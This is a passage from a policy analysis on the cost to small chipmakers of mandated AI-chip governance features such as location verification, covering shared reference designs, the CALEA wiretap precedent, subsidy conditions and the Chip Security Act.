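A maker that reuses the feature in later generations can spread the cost further. If the small maker spends another $10 million on each of two later generations and sells 20,000 chips of each, the feature costs $70 million across 60,000 chips, or $1,167 a chip, which is 3.9 percent of the price. But the maker has to find the first $50 million before anyone knows whether there will be a second generation.

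The last row suggests that location verification in software would be a small barrier, even for the small maker. The barrier is far higher if the rule requires a hardened module, or if the small maker has to redesign its chip to hold a protected key. A government can therefore help challengers a lot by requiring only what it needs.

### Ways to lower the barrier

A government could pay for an open reference design, a working design that any company may copy. CNAS recommended that NIST create such designs. If five challengers each spent $50 million on their own features, they would spend $250 million. One shared design for $50 million and five integrations at $5 million each would cost $75 million. Caliptra, an open design developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a partial example. It is a block inside a chip that establishes the chip's identity and measures its firmware. Outsiders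 can also inspect an open design for back doors, which may reassure buyers.

If every company used the same published design, they would all copy its flaws, which would again create a single point of failure. A small chipmaker would also still need its own specialists and tests, because resistance to physical attack depends partly on how each company lays out and packages its chip.

If a private company owns the best module, the government could require it to license the module on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. For a small maker, how the fee is charged matters more than whether the terms are called fair. A maker that sells 20,000 chips would pay $250 a chip under a flat fee of $5 million. A royalty of $25 a chip would cost it $500,000 in total, and a large maker would pay the same amount per chip. But companies often disagree about what is fair, and a challenger could run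 out of money before a court decides. A challenger that licenses a module from a competitor may also have to reveal its plans for unreleased chips, which was one of the Federal Trade Commission's objections to Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm.

A performance-based rule specifies the result and lets each company choose how to achieve it. It might require weekly proof that a chip is in an approved country, with a maximum error of 500 kilometres. Such a rule suits unusual architectures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains that the suitable method depends on the type of chip, the precision required, power use, performance and cost. Feldgoise and his co-authors recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security initially accept any method that meets their four criteria. The House text quoted by Rehman would similarly allow software,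 firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms.

The regulator then has to evaluate every method that companies submit, and one bad approval is enough for a buyer looking for weak checks. A small chipmaker may also spend $5 million on a design that the regulator rejects. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing at least one method that it promises to accept, while still letting companies propose others.

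Phased deadlines let small makers add a feature during a redesign they had already planned. But chips last for years, and a maker of 20,000 chips a year that gets two more years than its competitors can sell 40,000 chips without the feature. That is more than 50 times the roughly 750 H100s at which the remote-access rule starts to apply to a data centre, though the small maker's chips might be less powerful. Rehman considers even the House bill's one-year deadline too long, given how fast AI is advancing.

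Governments can also phase in the features themselves, so that every company starts at the same time with something easy. CNAS proposed starting with firmware, then making devices tamper-evident, and hardening later generations further. This leaves fewer chips without any check, but the early checks are weaker, and a government may never reach the later stages.

A small-volume exemption is the simplest way to help a new company, but also the riskiest for control. If makers of up to 20,000 chips a year are exempt, ten of them could sell 200,000 exempt chips a year. That would be only 2% of a market of ten million, but it would give a determined buyer ten legal suppliers.

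An exemption can also discourage growth. Suppose a maker at the exemption's sales limit earns $6,000 on each chip and would have to spend $50 million on the feature if it sold one more. It would need to sell about 8,333 more chips to recover the cost. A better exemption would excuse small makers from building the feature but still require audits and sales records. In the earlier example with ten data centres, audits cost $10 a chip, so even a small maker could afford them.

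### The telephone wiretap precedent

The United States faced a similar problem when telephone companies moved to digital networks. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, and Congress had to find a way to impose this duty on both national carriers and small local ones.

Under CALEA, who paid for compliance depended on the age of the equipment. The Attorney General could reimburse carriers for reasonable modifications to equipment installed or deployed by 1 January 1995, and Congress authorised $500 million for this. If a carrier asked for payment and the government did not agree to pay, the law treated the old equipment as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay to make newer equipment comply, but they could ask the Federal Communications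 Commission (FCC) to find that compliance was not "reasonably achievable". The FCC had to consider, among other things, the carrier's financial resources and the effect on competition. If the FCC agreed, the government could pay the extra cost or do without the capability.

A chip law could have the government pay for changes to chips that companies had already designed when the law passed, and let small makers apply for help with later ones. To keep a small maker's cost at 1 percent of the chip's price, or $6 million in total, the government would have to pay $44 million of a $50 million change. If a shared module were available for $5 million, the maker's cost would already be below that limit and the government would not have to pay it anything. Reimbursement gives companies little reason to keep costs down, so the government needs auditors to decide which costs are reasonable.

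The FBI, which managed the reimbursement money, spent much of it on licences for wiretap software from the manufacturers of telephone switches. Carriers could then get the software for their switches at little or no charge. This was more efficient than paying each carrier to develop its own software, because a few manufacturers supplied most of the industry. Paying once for a shared security module would apply the same idea to chips.

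CALEA also contains versions of several other remedies. It bars law enforcement agencies from dictating a particular design and treats a carrier that follows a published industry standard as compliant. Manufacturers must provide the necessary features to carriers at a reasonable charge. The deadline was October 1998, but the FCC postponed it for most carriers to June 2000, which shows that a phased deadline can slip.

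In 2006 the FCC confirmed that carriers could hire "trusted third parties" to handle wiretaps, although the carriers remained legally responsible. A small chip designer could similarly pay a specialist to run landmark servers and check the chips' replies. Some companies already offer such services, including GeoComply, which advertises one on its sales page *Location verification for export controls*. Outsourcing would replace part of the fixed cost with a fee, but the designer would still have to build a chip that can sign its replies.

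The comparison with telephones is limited because American regulators can sanction a carrier whose network is in the United States, whereas an exported chip belongs to someone abroad who may want the check to fail. A compulsory capability can also attract attackers. In 2024 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into American telephone companies and, according to press reports, reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. A location check would tell such hackers little beyond where chips are, but operating licences would be a more valuable target because anyone who controlled the system that issued them might be able to shut down other people's data centres.

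## Attaching hardware features to subsidies and public purchasing

The US government paid for wiretap software with money that Congress had set aside for that purpose. Adding governance features to AI chips might not require a new fund, because several governments already spend billions on chip companies. These governments could require companies that take subsidies to build a hardware governance feature, such as location verification, into their chips. But most of the money goes to companies that manufacture chips, while the feature has to come mainly from the companies that design them.

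### American grants and the Intel stake

The CHIPS Act's main fund held $50 billion, with $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research. By January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 factory projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The largest awards went to TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung. By August 2026, the total had reached 49 projects at 24 companies, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026).

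The department pays companies as they complete agreed milestones. It had paid out only $13.1 billion, Manufacturing Dive reported from the same audit, so more than half of the money was still to come. A government can add a requirement more easily before it pays than afterwards. The department had already amended the awards of 14 companies, and the changes covered milestones and equity or profit-sharing.

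However, Congress provided new manufacturing money only through the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The department accepted a final set of proposals until 1 November, for factories that produce chip materials and chipmaking equipment. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, lists building or modernising a facility, preparing its site, training workers and covering reasonable operating expenses as permitted uses of this money, but doesn't list designing an accelerator.

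The research money suits a hardware condition better because chip designers can apply for it. NIST's *CHIPS Research and Development Office Broad Agency Announcement* (2026) invites American organisations to propose projects of at least $10 million. The topics include verifying the supply chain and writing standards for the security and origin of chips. NIST negotiates each agreement separately, and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025) explains that the standard terms of federal grants and contracts don't apply. Officials could therefore require a hardware feature in one agreement without changing the rules for every grant. NIST can also fund a project in phases, so it could withhold the second payment until a location check works.

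In July 2026 the Department of Commerce signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million of research money in return for minority stakes. Extropic, which designs an experimental AI chip that computes with random heat fluctuations, could receive up to $75 million. OBSIDIA could receive up to $34 million for equipment that detects counterfeit or malicious components. That equipment could help establish a chip's origin but not its later location.

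The government's largest stake is in Intel. The Biden administration had awarded the company up to $7.9 billion, payable as Intel finished buildings or reached production targets. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take shares instead. According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, Intel received $5.7 billion when the deal closed, without having to meet the remaining milestones for that money. Up to $3.2 billion more depends on Intel's work for Secure Enclave, which supports chipmaking for the US government. The full 9.9 percent stake includes shares that Intel releases only as it receives those payments.

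This exchange made it harder for the government to impose a new duty on Intel, because it can no longer withhold the $5.7 billion and generally has to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends. But one of the deal's terms is a useful model for a condition. If Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent, the government may buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. A government could write a similar option into an agreement with a chip designer and use it if the designer sold accelerators without a required feature. The other shareholders would then bear the penalty, and the company would not need cash to pay it.

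### Support for challengers in other countries

Britain has less money to offer, but more of it goes to chip designers. The government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) combines over £1.1 billion of public and private investment, including £750 million for a supercomputer, of which £400 million is for specialised chips. The first £150 million of that £400 million is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist if it meets a stated specification. The government planned to award this commitment in summer 2026 and then spend the other £250 million on more chips.

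To qualify for the first purchase, the new chips have to outperform the best current hardware, according to the UK government's press release *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026). The plan also provides £18 million for research on hardware security, including ways to prevent attacks on a computer's memory, but it doesn't mention tracking chips or verifying how customers use them.

The British state also invests directly in challengers through its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. It has bought shares in the AI chip designer Olix, as announced in the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, and in November 2026 it joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, another AI chip designer.

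The European Union, Japan and South Korea have their own programmes. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to attract 43 billion euros of public and private investment, and European public money is helping Axelera AI develop a data-centre chip. Japan is funding Rapidus, a new foundry, and South Korea has supported domestic chip designers such as Rebellions.

No American or British programme is publicly known to require a hardware governance feature. An individual agreement could still include such a requirement, since officials negotiate many of the terms privately. The European, Japanese and South Korean programmes have separate terms, so they could require one even if the American and British programmes do not.

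### Proposals to reward chip security

In its 2024 report, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department use "advance export market commitments" to reward chip designers for developing security features. The name comes from advance market commitments, which governments have used to encourage new vaccines by promising to buy them. Under the CNAS proposal, the government would instead promise companies better access to foreign customers if they put certain features in their export-controlled chips. For example, it could promise not to extend export controls to more countries, or to stop routinely refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China. A summary by IAPS, CNAS's partner on the report, shortens the name to "advance market commitments", so readers could miss that the government wouldn't buy anything.

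Promising access to export markets costs no public money, and it appeals most to companies that have lost the most sales to export controls. It could therefore influence Nvidia, which has little use for a grant. But companies would have to rely on the promise for years while they developed the features, and a new administration could change the policy. The government can also use up what it has to offer. When Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a share of the proceeds, he granted access that he might have exchanged for security features.

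CNAS recommended funding research that companies could share. NIST would coordinate the funding with other funders, including DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. For example, university and commercial laboratories could develop tamper-proof enclosures, and a public prize could reward people who find security flaws in existing chips. NIST's current research programme seems broad enough to fund some of this work if someone applies.

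No later published proposal seems to tie grants, research funds or government purchasing to such features. The best-known bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, relies on export rules.

### The CHIPS Act guardrails as a precedent

The CHIPS Act does contain another set of security conditions, usually called its guardrails. For ten years, a company that accepts manufacturing money may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for older types of chip. It also may not do joint research with certain foreign organisations, or license technology to them, if the technology raises national security concerns. A company that breaks either rule can lose the full award plus interest, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*.

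Congress left several terms for the Commerce Department to define. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) describes the department's first proposed definitions. The ban would apply to transactions worth $100,000 or more that expanded a factory's capacity by over 5 percent. Companies could still build factories for older chips, such as 28-nanometre logic chips, if at least 85 percent of the output went into products for use in the four countries.

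The department received 27 comments from industry. The final version, NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), took effect that November. Crowell & Moring (2023) noted that it left more terms to negotiation with each company than the proposal did and covered fewer of a recipient's affiliates. Under the proposal, a grant to one company in an investment fund's portfolio could have restricted all the fund's other companies.

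A hardware condition on a subsidy would need to define carefully which companies and chips it covers. If it covered only the company that signed the agreement, the owner could take the grant through one subsidiary and sell chips without the feature through another. Covering every affiliate might lead an investor to advise the company not to apply. Officials would also have to decide whether "AI accelerator" includes gaming cards, and whether the condition applies to chips the company designed before it took the grant.

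Monitoring of the guardrails depends heavily on what companies report. Companies have to notify the department even when they use an exception. The proposed rule would have made them keep records for the ten years of the agreement and for seven years after any significant transaction (Venable, 2023). If officials suspected a banned expansion, they would review it with the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence and make an initial decision within 90 days. The company would then have 14 days to ask them to reconsider. Officials could demand the money back, or waive repayment and impose other measures, but the proposal didn't allow this waiver for banned research or licensing.

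The guardrails' penalties have had little public testing. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had not identified any award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced. The threat of penalties may have deterred recipients from expanding in China, but recipients may also have had no plans to expand there, or officials may have missed violations. Separately, GAO found weaknesses in how the same office monitors fraud in the programme. According to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program*, the department relied mainly on pre-award documents and lacked written procedures for monitoring after it made the awards.

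A hardware feature would be harder to monitor than a factory, which takes years to build and is difficult to hide. A chip designer could disable location verification in a single shipment by changing the firmware. Officials would need to test chips from ordinary shipments, since a company could specially prepare any samples it sent them.

The penalty also has to outweigh the profit from cheating. Suppose a chip designer has received a $75 million grant, and selling chips without the feature to a banned buyer would earn it an extra $50 million in profit. If repaying the grant is the only penalty, cheating is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above two-thirds. A start-up may also have spent the grant by the time it is caught and be unable to repay it. Withholding future payments is more reliable, but it only works if more payments are due.

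Critics of the CHIPS Act complain that its many conditions slow it down. President Biden signed it into law in August 2022, but the first final award came in September 2024. One applicant said in 2024 that getting the money had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". Samsung and TSMC postponed factories while they waited, and TSMC cited uncertainty about the funding as one reason. In June 2026, 12 companies with preliminary agreements still had no final award. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could judge applicants on fewer criteria, but warns that this could increase risk and weaken accountability.

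It is unclear how much of the delay came from the guardrails. Officials also had to consider goals such as attracting private investment and helping underserved regions, and companies blamed some delays on shortages of skilled workers, weak demand and environmental reviews. A hardware condition would probably slow awards most if officials negotiated the technical details with every applicant. They could save time by publishing one acceptable way to meet the condition before inviting applications.

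### Working out an advance market commitment

An advance market commitment doesn't need a clawback for failed development, because the government pays only for chips that meet the specification. However, if a feature has a fixed cost $F$ and the government orders $Q$ chips, the price has to include a premium of at least $F/Q$ per chip for the company to recover that cost from the order.

If a government orders 10,000 chips from a small chipmaker that would have to spend $50 million on its own feature, a premium of $3,000 a chip would raise $30 million and leave the company $20 million short. The company would probably ignore the offer unless it expected other customers to pay the difference. A premium of $5,000 a chip would cover the full cost. If the company could integrate a shared security module for $5 million instead, a premium of $500 a chip would be enough.

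The table adds a smaller order of 2,000 chips. All the figures are assumptions.

| Chips ordered from each company | Premium per chip | Money raised | Shortfall with its own $50 million feature | Shortfall with a $5 million shared module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $500 | $5 million | $45 million | None |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $30 million | $20 million | None |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $50 million | None | None |
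| 2,000 | $5,000 | $10 million | $40 million | None |

The smaller order matters if the government wants several challengers. Giving one company the whole order for 10,000 chips would help only that company. If the government split the order equally among five companies, each would need a premium of $25,000 a chip to pay for its own feature, almost as much as the $30,000 the chip itself might cost. With a shared module, each would need $2,500 a chip. The government would pay $250 million in premiums for separate features, or $25 million for a shared module plus the cost of developing it. It would therefore do better to fund the module before ordering the chips.

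These premiums are minimums because a company has to spend the money before it gets paid, and it may fail. If it borrows $50 million for two years at 15 percent interest, it will owe about $66 million, which raises the premium it needs on each of 10,000 chips from $5,000 to about $6,600. If it thinks it has an 80 percent chance of meeting the specification, it needs a premium of about $8,300 per chip to break even on average. A large company with cash can accept this risk more easily than a start-up, so a government that wants to help start-ups may have to pay part of the cost in advance.

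Britain's £150 million commitment illustrates how much of a real budget a feature might take. If a novel chip cost £25,000, the government could buy 6,000. The $50 million feature would cost about £36 million, nearly a quarter of the budget, or £6,000 a chip. Integrating a shared module would take only about 2 percent. According to the British plan, procurement can set expectations for security as well as performance, so officials could add a governance feature to the specification for the later £250 million purchase.

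A purchasing contract that requires location verification only in the government's own chips would be of little use, because a government already knows where its supercomputer is. A company could build the feature into the 10,000 chips it sells to the government, then sell 100,000 similar chips without it to other customers. To get more for its money, the government would have to require the feature in every accelerator of that type that the company sells, including exports.

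### Companies that the condition does not reach

A factory grant could require a foundry to refuse chip designs that lack a certified location feature, though it could not require the foundry to rewrite the firmware of its customers' chips. TSMC would be the obvious company to ask because it makes nearly all accelerators and its CHIPS Act award was worth up to $11.6 billion, including loans. But if the requirement applied only to the subsidized factories, it would cover chips made in Arizona and not those made in Taiwan.

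A duty on the whole company would cover far more chips, but TSMC might not accept it, because it would have to police its most important customers in return for a small part of the cost of its factories. When TSMC increased its planned investment, the government's share of its American project fell below 4 percent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in 2025 that grants of "4% or less" seemed more appropriate than larger ones. Smaller grants save public money, but a company also loses less by giving them up.

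Nvidia leaves a larger gap in coverage because it can do without a grant. Suppose the five challengers accept subsidies and apply the feature to 90 percent of their chips, but the leader ignores it. If the leader has half the sales, as in the earlier market, the governed share is only 45 percent. If the leader has 86 percent, the governed share is 12.6 percent. The earlier calculations gave much higher shares because they assumed that a rule also bound the leader.

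The condition could even work against the purpose of the subsidy. Customers who don't want a chip that reports its location could buy from Nvidia instead. The government would then have helped the challengers develop products while giving those customers a reason not to buy them.

Governments can influence Nvidia through public purchasing, though not through grants, because they buy its chips. *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, from Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT), describes a system with a general-purpose core from an established supplier and separate modules of specialised chips. Officials could require the same hardware feature in the core and the modules. But one supercomputer would be a small order for Nvidia, which might provide the feature only for that order. Several governments buying to the same specification would have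 more influence.

### When the government owns shares in a chip designer

A government that owns part of a chip designer can lose money by enforcing its rules. Fractile's November funding round valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. If a government owned 5 percent of a company worth £5 billion, and suspending the company's export licence halved its value, the government's stake would lose £125 million. Officials might still enforce the rule, but competitors would have reason to wonder whether officials would treat every company alike.

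The British government invests in its challengers, plans to buy chips from the most promising ones and offers them export finance. Its Export Control Joint Unit advises chip designers on licences and also runs the licensing system. A company that failed a hardware check could therefore create problems for the government as its investor, customer and regulator.

Shares do not necessarily give the government much control. At Intel, the US government may have had more influence before the deal than its votes give it now. A shareholder lawsuit described by Kasanmascheff cites Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned that the board could face unpredictable consequences if it rejected the deal. If the notes are accurate, the warning swayed the board without the government casting a vote. It also illustrates the danger that a government will use informal pressure to get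 what it could not easily justify as a published rule.

A government can reduce the conflict by giving the shares to a separate body that has no role in licensing decisions. It could also put the hardware requirement in a contract or export rule that competitors can see, instead of asking for it as a shareholder. Even with both steps, strict enforcement would cause a financial loss, but the officials who decide on a suspension would no longer be responsible for the investment.

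### When companies decline the money

A company will turn down a subsidy if meeting its conditions costs more than the subsidy is worth. Suppose a challenger would have to spend $50 million on a required feature and expects to lose 2,000 sales to customers who don't want it. If it earns $6,000 on each chip, the lost sales cost $12 million, which brings the cost of the condition to $62 million. A $40 million grant wouldn't be enough. If the challenger could use a shared module for $5 million instead, the condition would cost $17 million and the same grant would be attractive.

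Subsidies may be least persuasive to Nvidia's strongest challengers, which can use private money if public money comes with expensive requirements. Fractile's investors include CapitalG and Lightspeed, and Olix raised $220 million earlier in 2026. A challenger that private investors have rejected is more likely to accept the terms, but less likely to take much of the market from Nvidia.

Companies also differ in how much they would lose by complying. A designer that sells only to American universities could add location verification without losing many customers. One that relies on resellers in countries with a lot of smuggling might lose a large part of its sales, so it has more reason to refuse the grant. If only the first company accepts, officials could find full compliance among the companies they fund even though the chips most likely to reach banned buyers have no location verification.

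## Attaching hardware features to export and sale

A chip designer must follow export rules to sell abroad legally, whereas it can turn down a grant. The main American proposal to write a hardware governance feature into those rules is the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced it in the House in May 2025 with Bill Foster, a Democrat. Tom Cotton, a Republican, is the lead sponsor in the Senate.

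The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In July, Senate leaders added the bill to a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last of the lawmakers whose agreement was needed to include it in the final defence bill. The Chip Security Act had not yet become law, but it was likely to, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

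Congressional leaders had not released the final text either. Eastland's sources called the changes to the export control bills "minimal" and specified only one, which concerned chipmaking tools. The best guide to the details is therefore Huizenga's earlier *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defence bill in June, though the final law could differ from it.

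### What the Chip Security Act would require

The June text covers accelerators that American export rules already classify as advanced, and computers that contain them. It leaves out central processors, network-switch chips and anything that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. Most gaming cards would therefore be exempt, even though some people use them for AI. This exemption helps Nvidia more than a challenger that makes only data-centre chips.

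The duty would apply when someone exports a covered chip, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not apply to chips that stay in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A foundry would have to add a feature only to chips it also designed, so TSMC would be exempt and Intel would be responsible only for its own designs. But the Commerce Department could demand information from anyone involved in making or selling an exported chip, including a foundry.

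Every exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to China or another forbidden destination. The text lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certifications by a company that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by timed signals, using software or firmware
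- any other method that the department finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill calls the company certifications "attestations", but they are signed statements, not the cryptographic attestations that a chip produces. Only an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the department considers reliable could sign one. An American company would also have to show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

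The Commerce Department would choose which mechanisms to accept and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It would have to report its plans to Congress within 210 days of the act becoming law, publish a proposed rule within 270 days, and have the final rule and the requirement in place within a year. If the act became law at the end of December 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027.

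In a second stage, the department would study stronger features within two years and then annually for three more years. Within two years of completing a study, it could choose to require any features it judged appropriate.

The final rule could also require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a check fails to confirm that a chip is outside forbidden countries, after allowing them a reasonable time to repair the fault. The Commerce Department could keep a register of the location and user of every covered chip abroad. Anyone who broke the rules would face the same penalties as for other export violations.

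One clause of the bill specifies that the act does not require kill switches, features that stop a chip working outside a set area, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, but it does not prohibit them. Another clause preserves the department's powers under other laws, so a future government could still try to impose a kill switch under one of those.

The department could waive the requirements only if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and other export powers had failed to deal with foreign chips that the rules do not cover. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand.

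### How the bill became more flexible

The bill changed a good deal after Huizenga introduced it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) contains the first round of changes, made in July 2025. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) is a discussion draft from that August. Rehman quotes the main passages of the version that the committee approved in March 2026.

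| | Original bill, May 2025 | Drafts, July and August 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location, with audits and certifications as listed options | Verify whether someone has diverted the chip | Verify whether someone has diverted the chip |
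| Duty to report problems | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Stronger features after a study | Required if judged appropriate | Required if judged appropriate | Optional | Optional |

Most of these changes reduce what the act would guarantee. In the summer of 2025, the drafters also removed requirements that Commerce study ways to verify what a chip is computing and ways to change how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally. Both requirements could have led to much more intrusive features.

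The reporting duty also changed. Under the 2025 drafts, a company with an export licence would have had to report "credible information" that a chip had moved, but it could avoid learning anything credible by asking few questions. The 2026 versions tie the report to a failed check, so the company would have to report a chip that stopped responding. This is a better design, but between March and June the drafters changed the wording from a rule that "includes" this duty to one that "may include" it.

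The June text also limits the main requirement to what is consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress, whereas the March version said "to the maximum extent practicable". If the department recommended little, it would not have to require much. The act's effect depends heavily on the officials who carry it out, and The Korea Times reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed this bill either.

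### Supporters, opponents and the cost estimate

The bill's sponsors argue that export controls achieve little if buyers can move the chips afterwards. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made this argument in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), saying that the United States needs confidence that exported chips "don’t end up in the hands of the Chinese military". The day before the committee voted for the bill, FDD Action, which campaigns for a tougher policy on China, urged members to support it in its *Action Alert* (2026). Three conservative organisations, including the think tank American Compass, later asked House leaders to keep the measure in the defence bill.

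After prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer, Cotton and Huizenga asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to begin carrying out some of the bill's provisions without waiting for Congress to pass it (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). They evidently thought he already had the authority to do so. If they were right, the bill would add a deadline and political backing more than new authority.

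The Center for AI Safety's campaign group, CAIS Action Fund, supports the bill as a way to make smuggling harder without a kill switch. Companies that sell location tracking, which would gain customers from the bill, also support it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that tracking mandates are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" is weaker against the 2026 text than against the original bill, because companies could comply through audits, which are neither new nor technically difficult.

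But the same flexibility leaves the bill open to the opposite criticism. Rehman objects to its "periodic" audits. An operator that knew the date of one could bring chips back for the day or remove evidence beforehand. Rehman compares this with nuclear inspections, which include unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones. The Commerce Department could solve this problem without another vote in Congress by accepting only audits that include short-notice visits. Rehman also wants the register of chips to be compulsory, because it might later help to verify an international treaty.

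A lack of money may be harder to fix. In its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the March version of the bill would require ten more full-time employees at Commerce, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or about $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The office doesn't mention staff to inspect foreign data centres, so it seems to assume that someone else would do most of the checking.

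The same estimate leaves out what a chip designer would spend on developing a feature, so it could mislead readers about what the bill would cost companies. It put the cost of the bill's private-sector mandates below $214 million a year, the level above which Congress gets a formal warning. That figure covers only companies that need no licence but would have to answer requests for information. Exporters of advanced chips already need licences that the government may refuse, so the law on these estimates does not count new licence conditions as mandates.

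### What an export rule costs a challenger

A small chipmaker can spread the cost of an export feature only over the chips it exports. Suppose a challenger sells 20,000 chips a year at $30,000 each and exports 8,000 of them. If it has to build its own $50 million feature, and needs it only for export, the cost is

$$\frac{\$50{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000} = \$6{,}250$$

per exported chip. The table compares this with a large maker that sells 5 million chips and also exports two-fifths of them. The audit figures assume one visit a year, at $20,000, for every 2,000 chips. All the inputs are assumptions.

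| Way to comply | Challenger exporting 8,000 chips | Large maker exporting 2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Own feature, $50 million | $6,250 a chip | $25 a chip |
| Shared module, $5 million | $625 a chip | $2.50 a chip |
| Software alone, $1 million | $125 a chip | $0.50 a chip |
| Annual audits | $10 a chip | $10 a chip |

At a gross margin of $6,000 a chip, the challenger earns $48 million from exports, which is less than the $50 million cost of the feature. It would do slightly better to stop exporting than to build the feature, but it would then have to recover the design cost from 12,000 domestic sales. If designing each year's product costs $100 million, the challenger makes $20 million when it can export freely, loses $28 million if it gives up exports, and loses $30 million if it builds the feature. With audits, it spends $80,000 and keeps almost all of the $20 million profit.

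Whether the Chip Security Act favours incumbents therefore depends mostly on which mechanisms the Commerce Department treats as equivalent. If the department accepted audits and software checks for every destination, the act would be a small burden even for a challenger. But if it accepted only timed signals for shipments to Malaysia, for example, a challenger whose chips had no protected key could not sell there until its next design. Nvidia would lose nothing because it already has location software.

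Company certifications could help a different set of large companies. Google can sign a statement about TPUs in its own foreign data centres because it designed the chips, runs the buildings and controls repairs. A challenger that sells to a neocloud in Singapore cannot do this, and would need a customer that qualifies, such as the foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company. Certification therefore gives challengers a reason to sell to the biggest buyers.

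The deadlines matter less if companies can comply through paperwork alone. Under the June text, a company might learn the exact requirements only from the proposed rule, which could come 95 days before the requirement takes effect. A challenger could arrange audits in that time and perhaps update its software, but it could not change its silicon. If it needed new silicon and could not export for two years while it waited, it would lose $96 million in gross margin. The department's report to Congress would give about two months' more notice if the proposed rule followed it closely.

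A threshold could exempt small exporters. The June text has none, although the power to vary the mechanisms by company might allow something similar. With such an exemption, a buyer could collect unchecked chips from several exempt companies, and audits cost so little that the exemption is hard to justify.

Performance thresholds in export rules tend to favour large companies. The rules cover a chip only if it is fast enough, so after the United States restricted sales to China in 2022, Nvidia made slower versions of its products to stay under the limits. It could afford to because it expected to sell a great many of them. A challenger with one product and 8,000 exports usually can't make a second version, so it has to comply with the rule or leave the market.

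### Larger exports for chips with better security

An export rule can also reward the use of security mechanisms. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department consider incentives for adopting them and recommend whether chips that have them should be allowed into more countries. The August 2025 draft was more specific and suggested faster licensing for chips with the stronger features.

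An earlier proposal would have gone further, with a "High Security" certification for chips that resist tampering and misuse, which exporters could have shipped in larger numbers. The proposal was written for the AI Diffusion Rule, published by the Biden administration in January 2025. The rule limited most countries, with some exceptions, to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, which removed the proposal's incentive because exporters would no longer need permission to exceed those limits.

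A similar scheme could return with any future quota. Suppose a certified chip counted as half a chip. A country with room for 8,000 more chips could then import 8,000 ordinary ones or 16,000 certified ones, so buyers would prefer certified chips whenever the quota was tight. The first company to get its chips certified would take sales from its competitors. That could be an incumbent that could afford certification before its challengers, but it could also be a start-up that had designed tamper resistance into its only chip, since Nvidia might take longer to add the feature to a whole range of products.

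Rewards, unlike a compulsory rule, also leave some chips as easy to divert as before, because a designer that is happy with its existing quota has no reason to seek certification. The government would have to keep the ordinary limit low enough for the reward to matter, which would annoy allies, and check uncertified chips in some other way.

### Foster's proposal for a licence check

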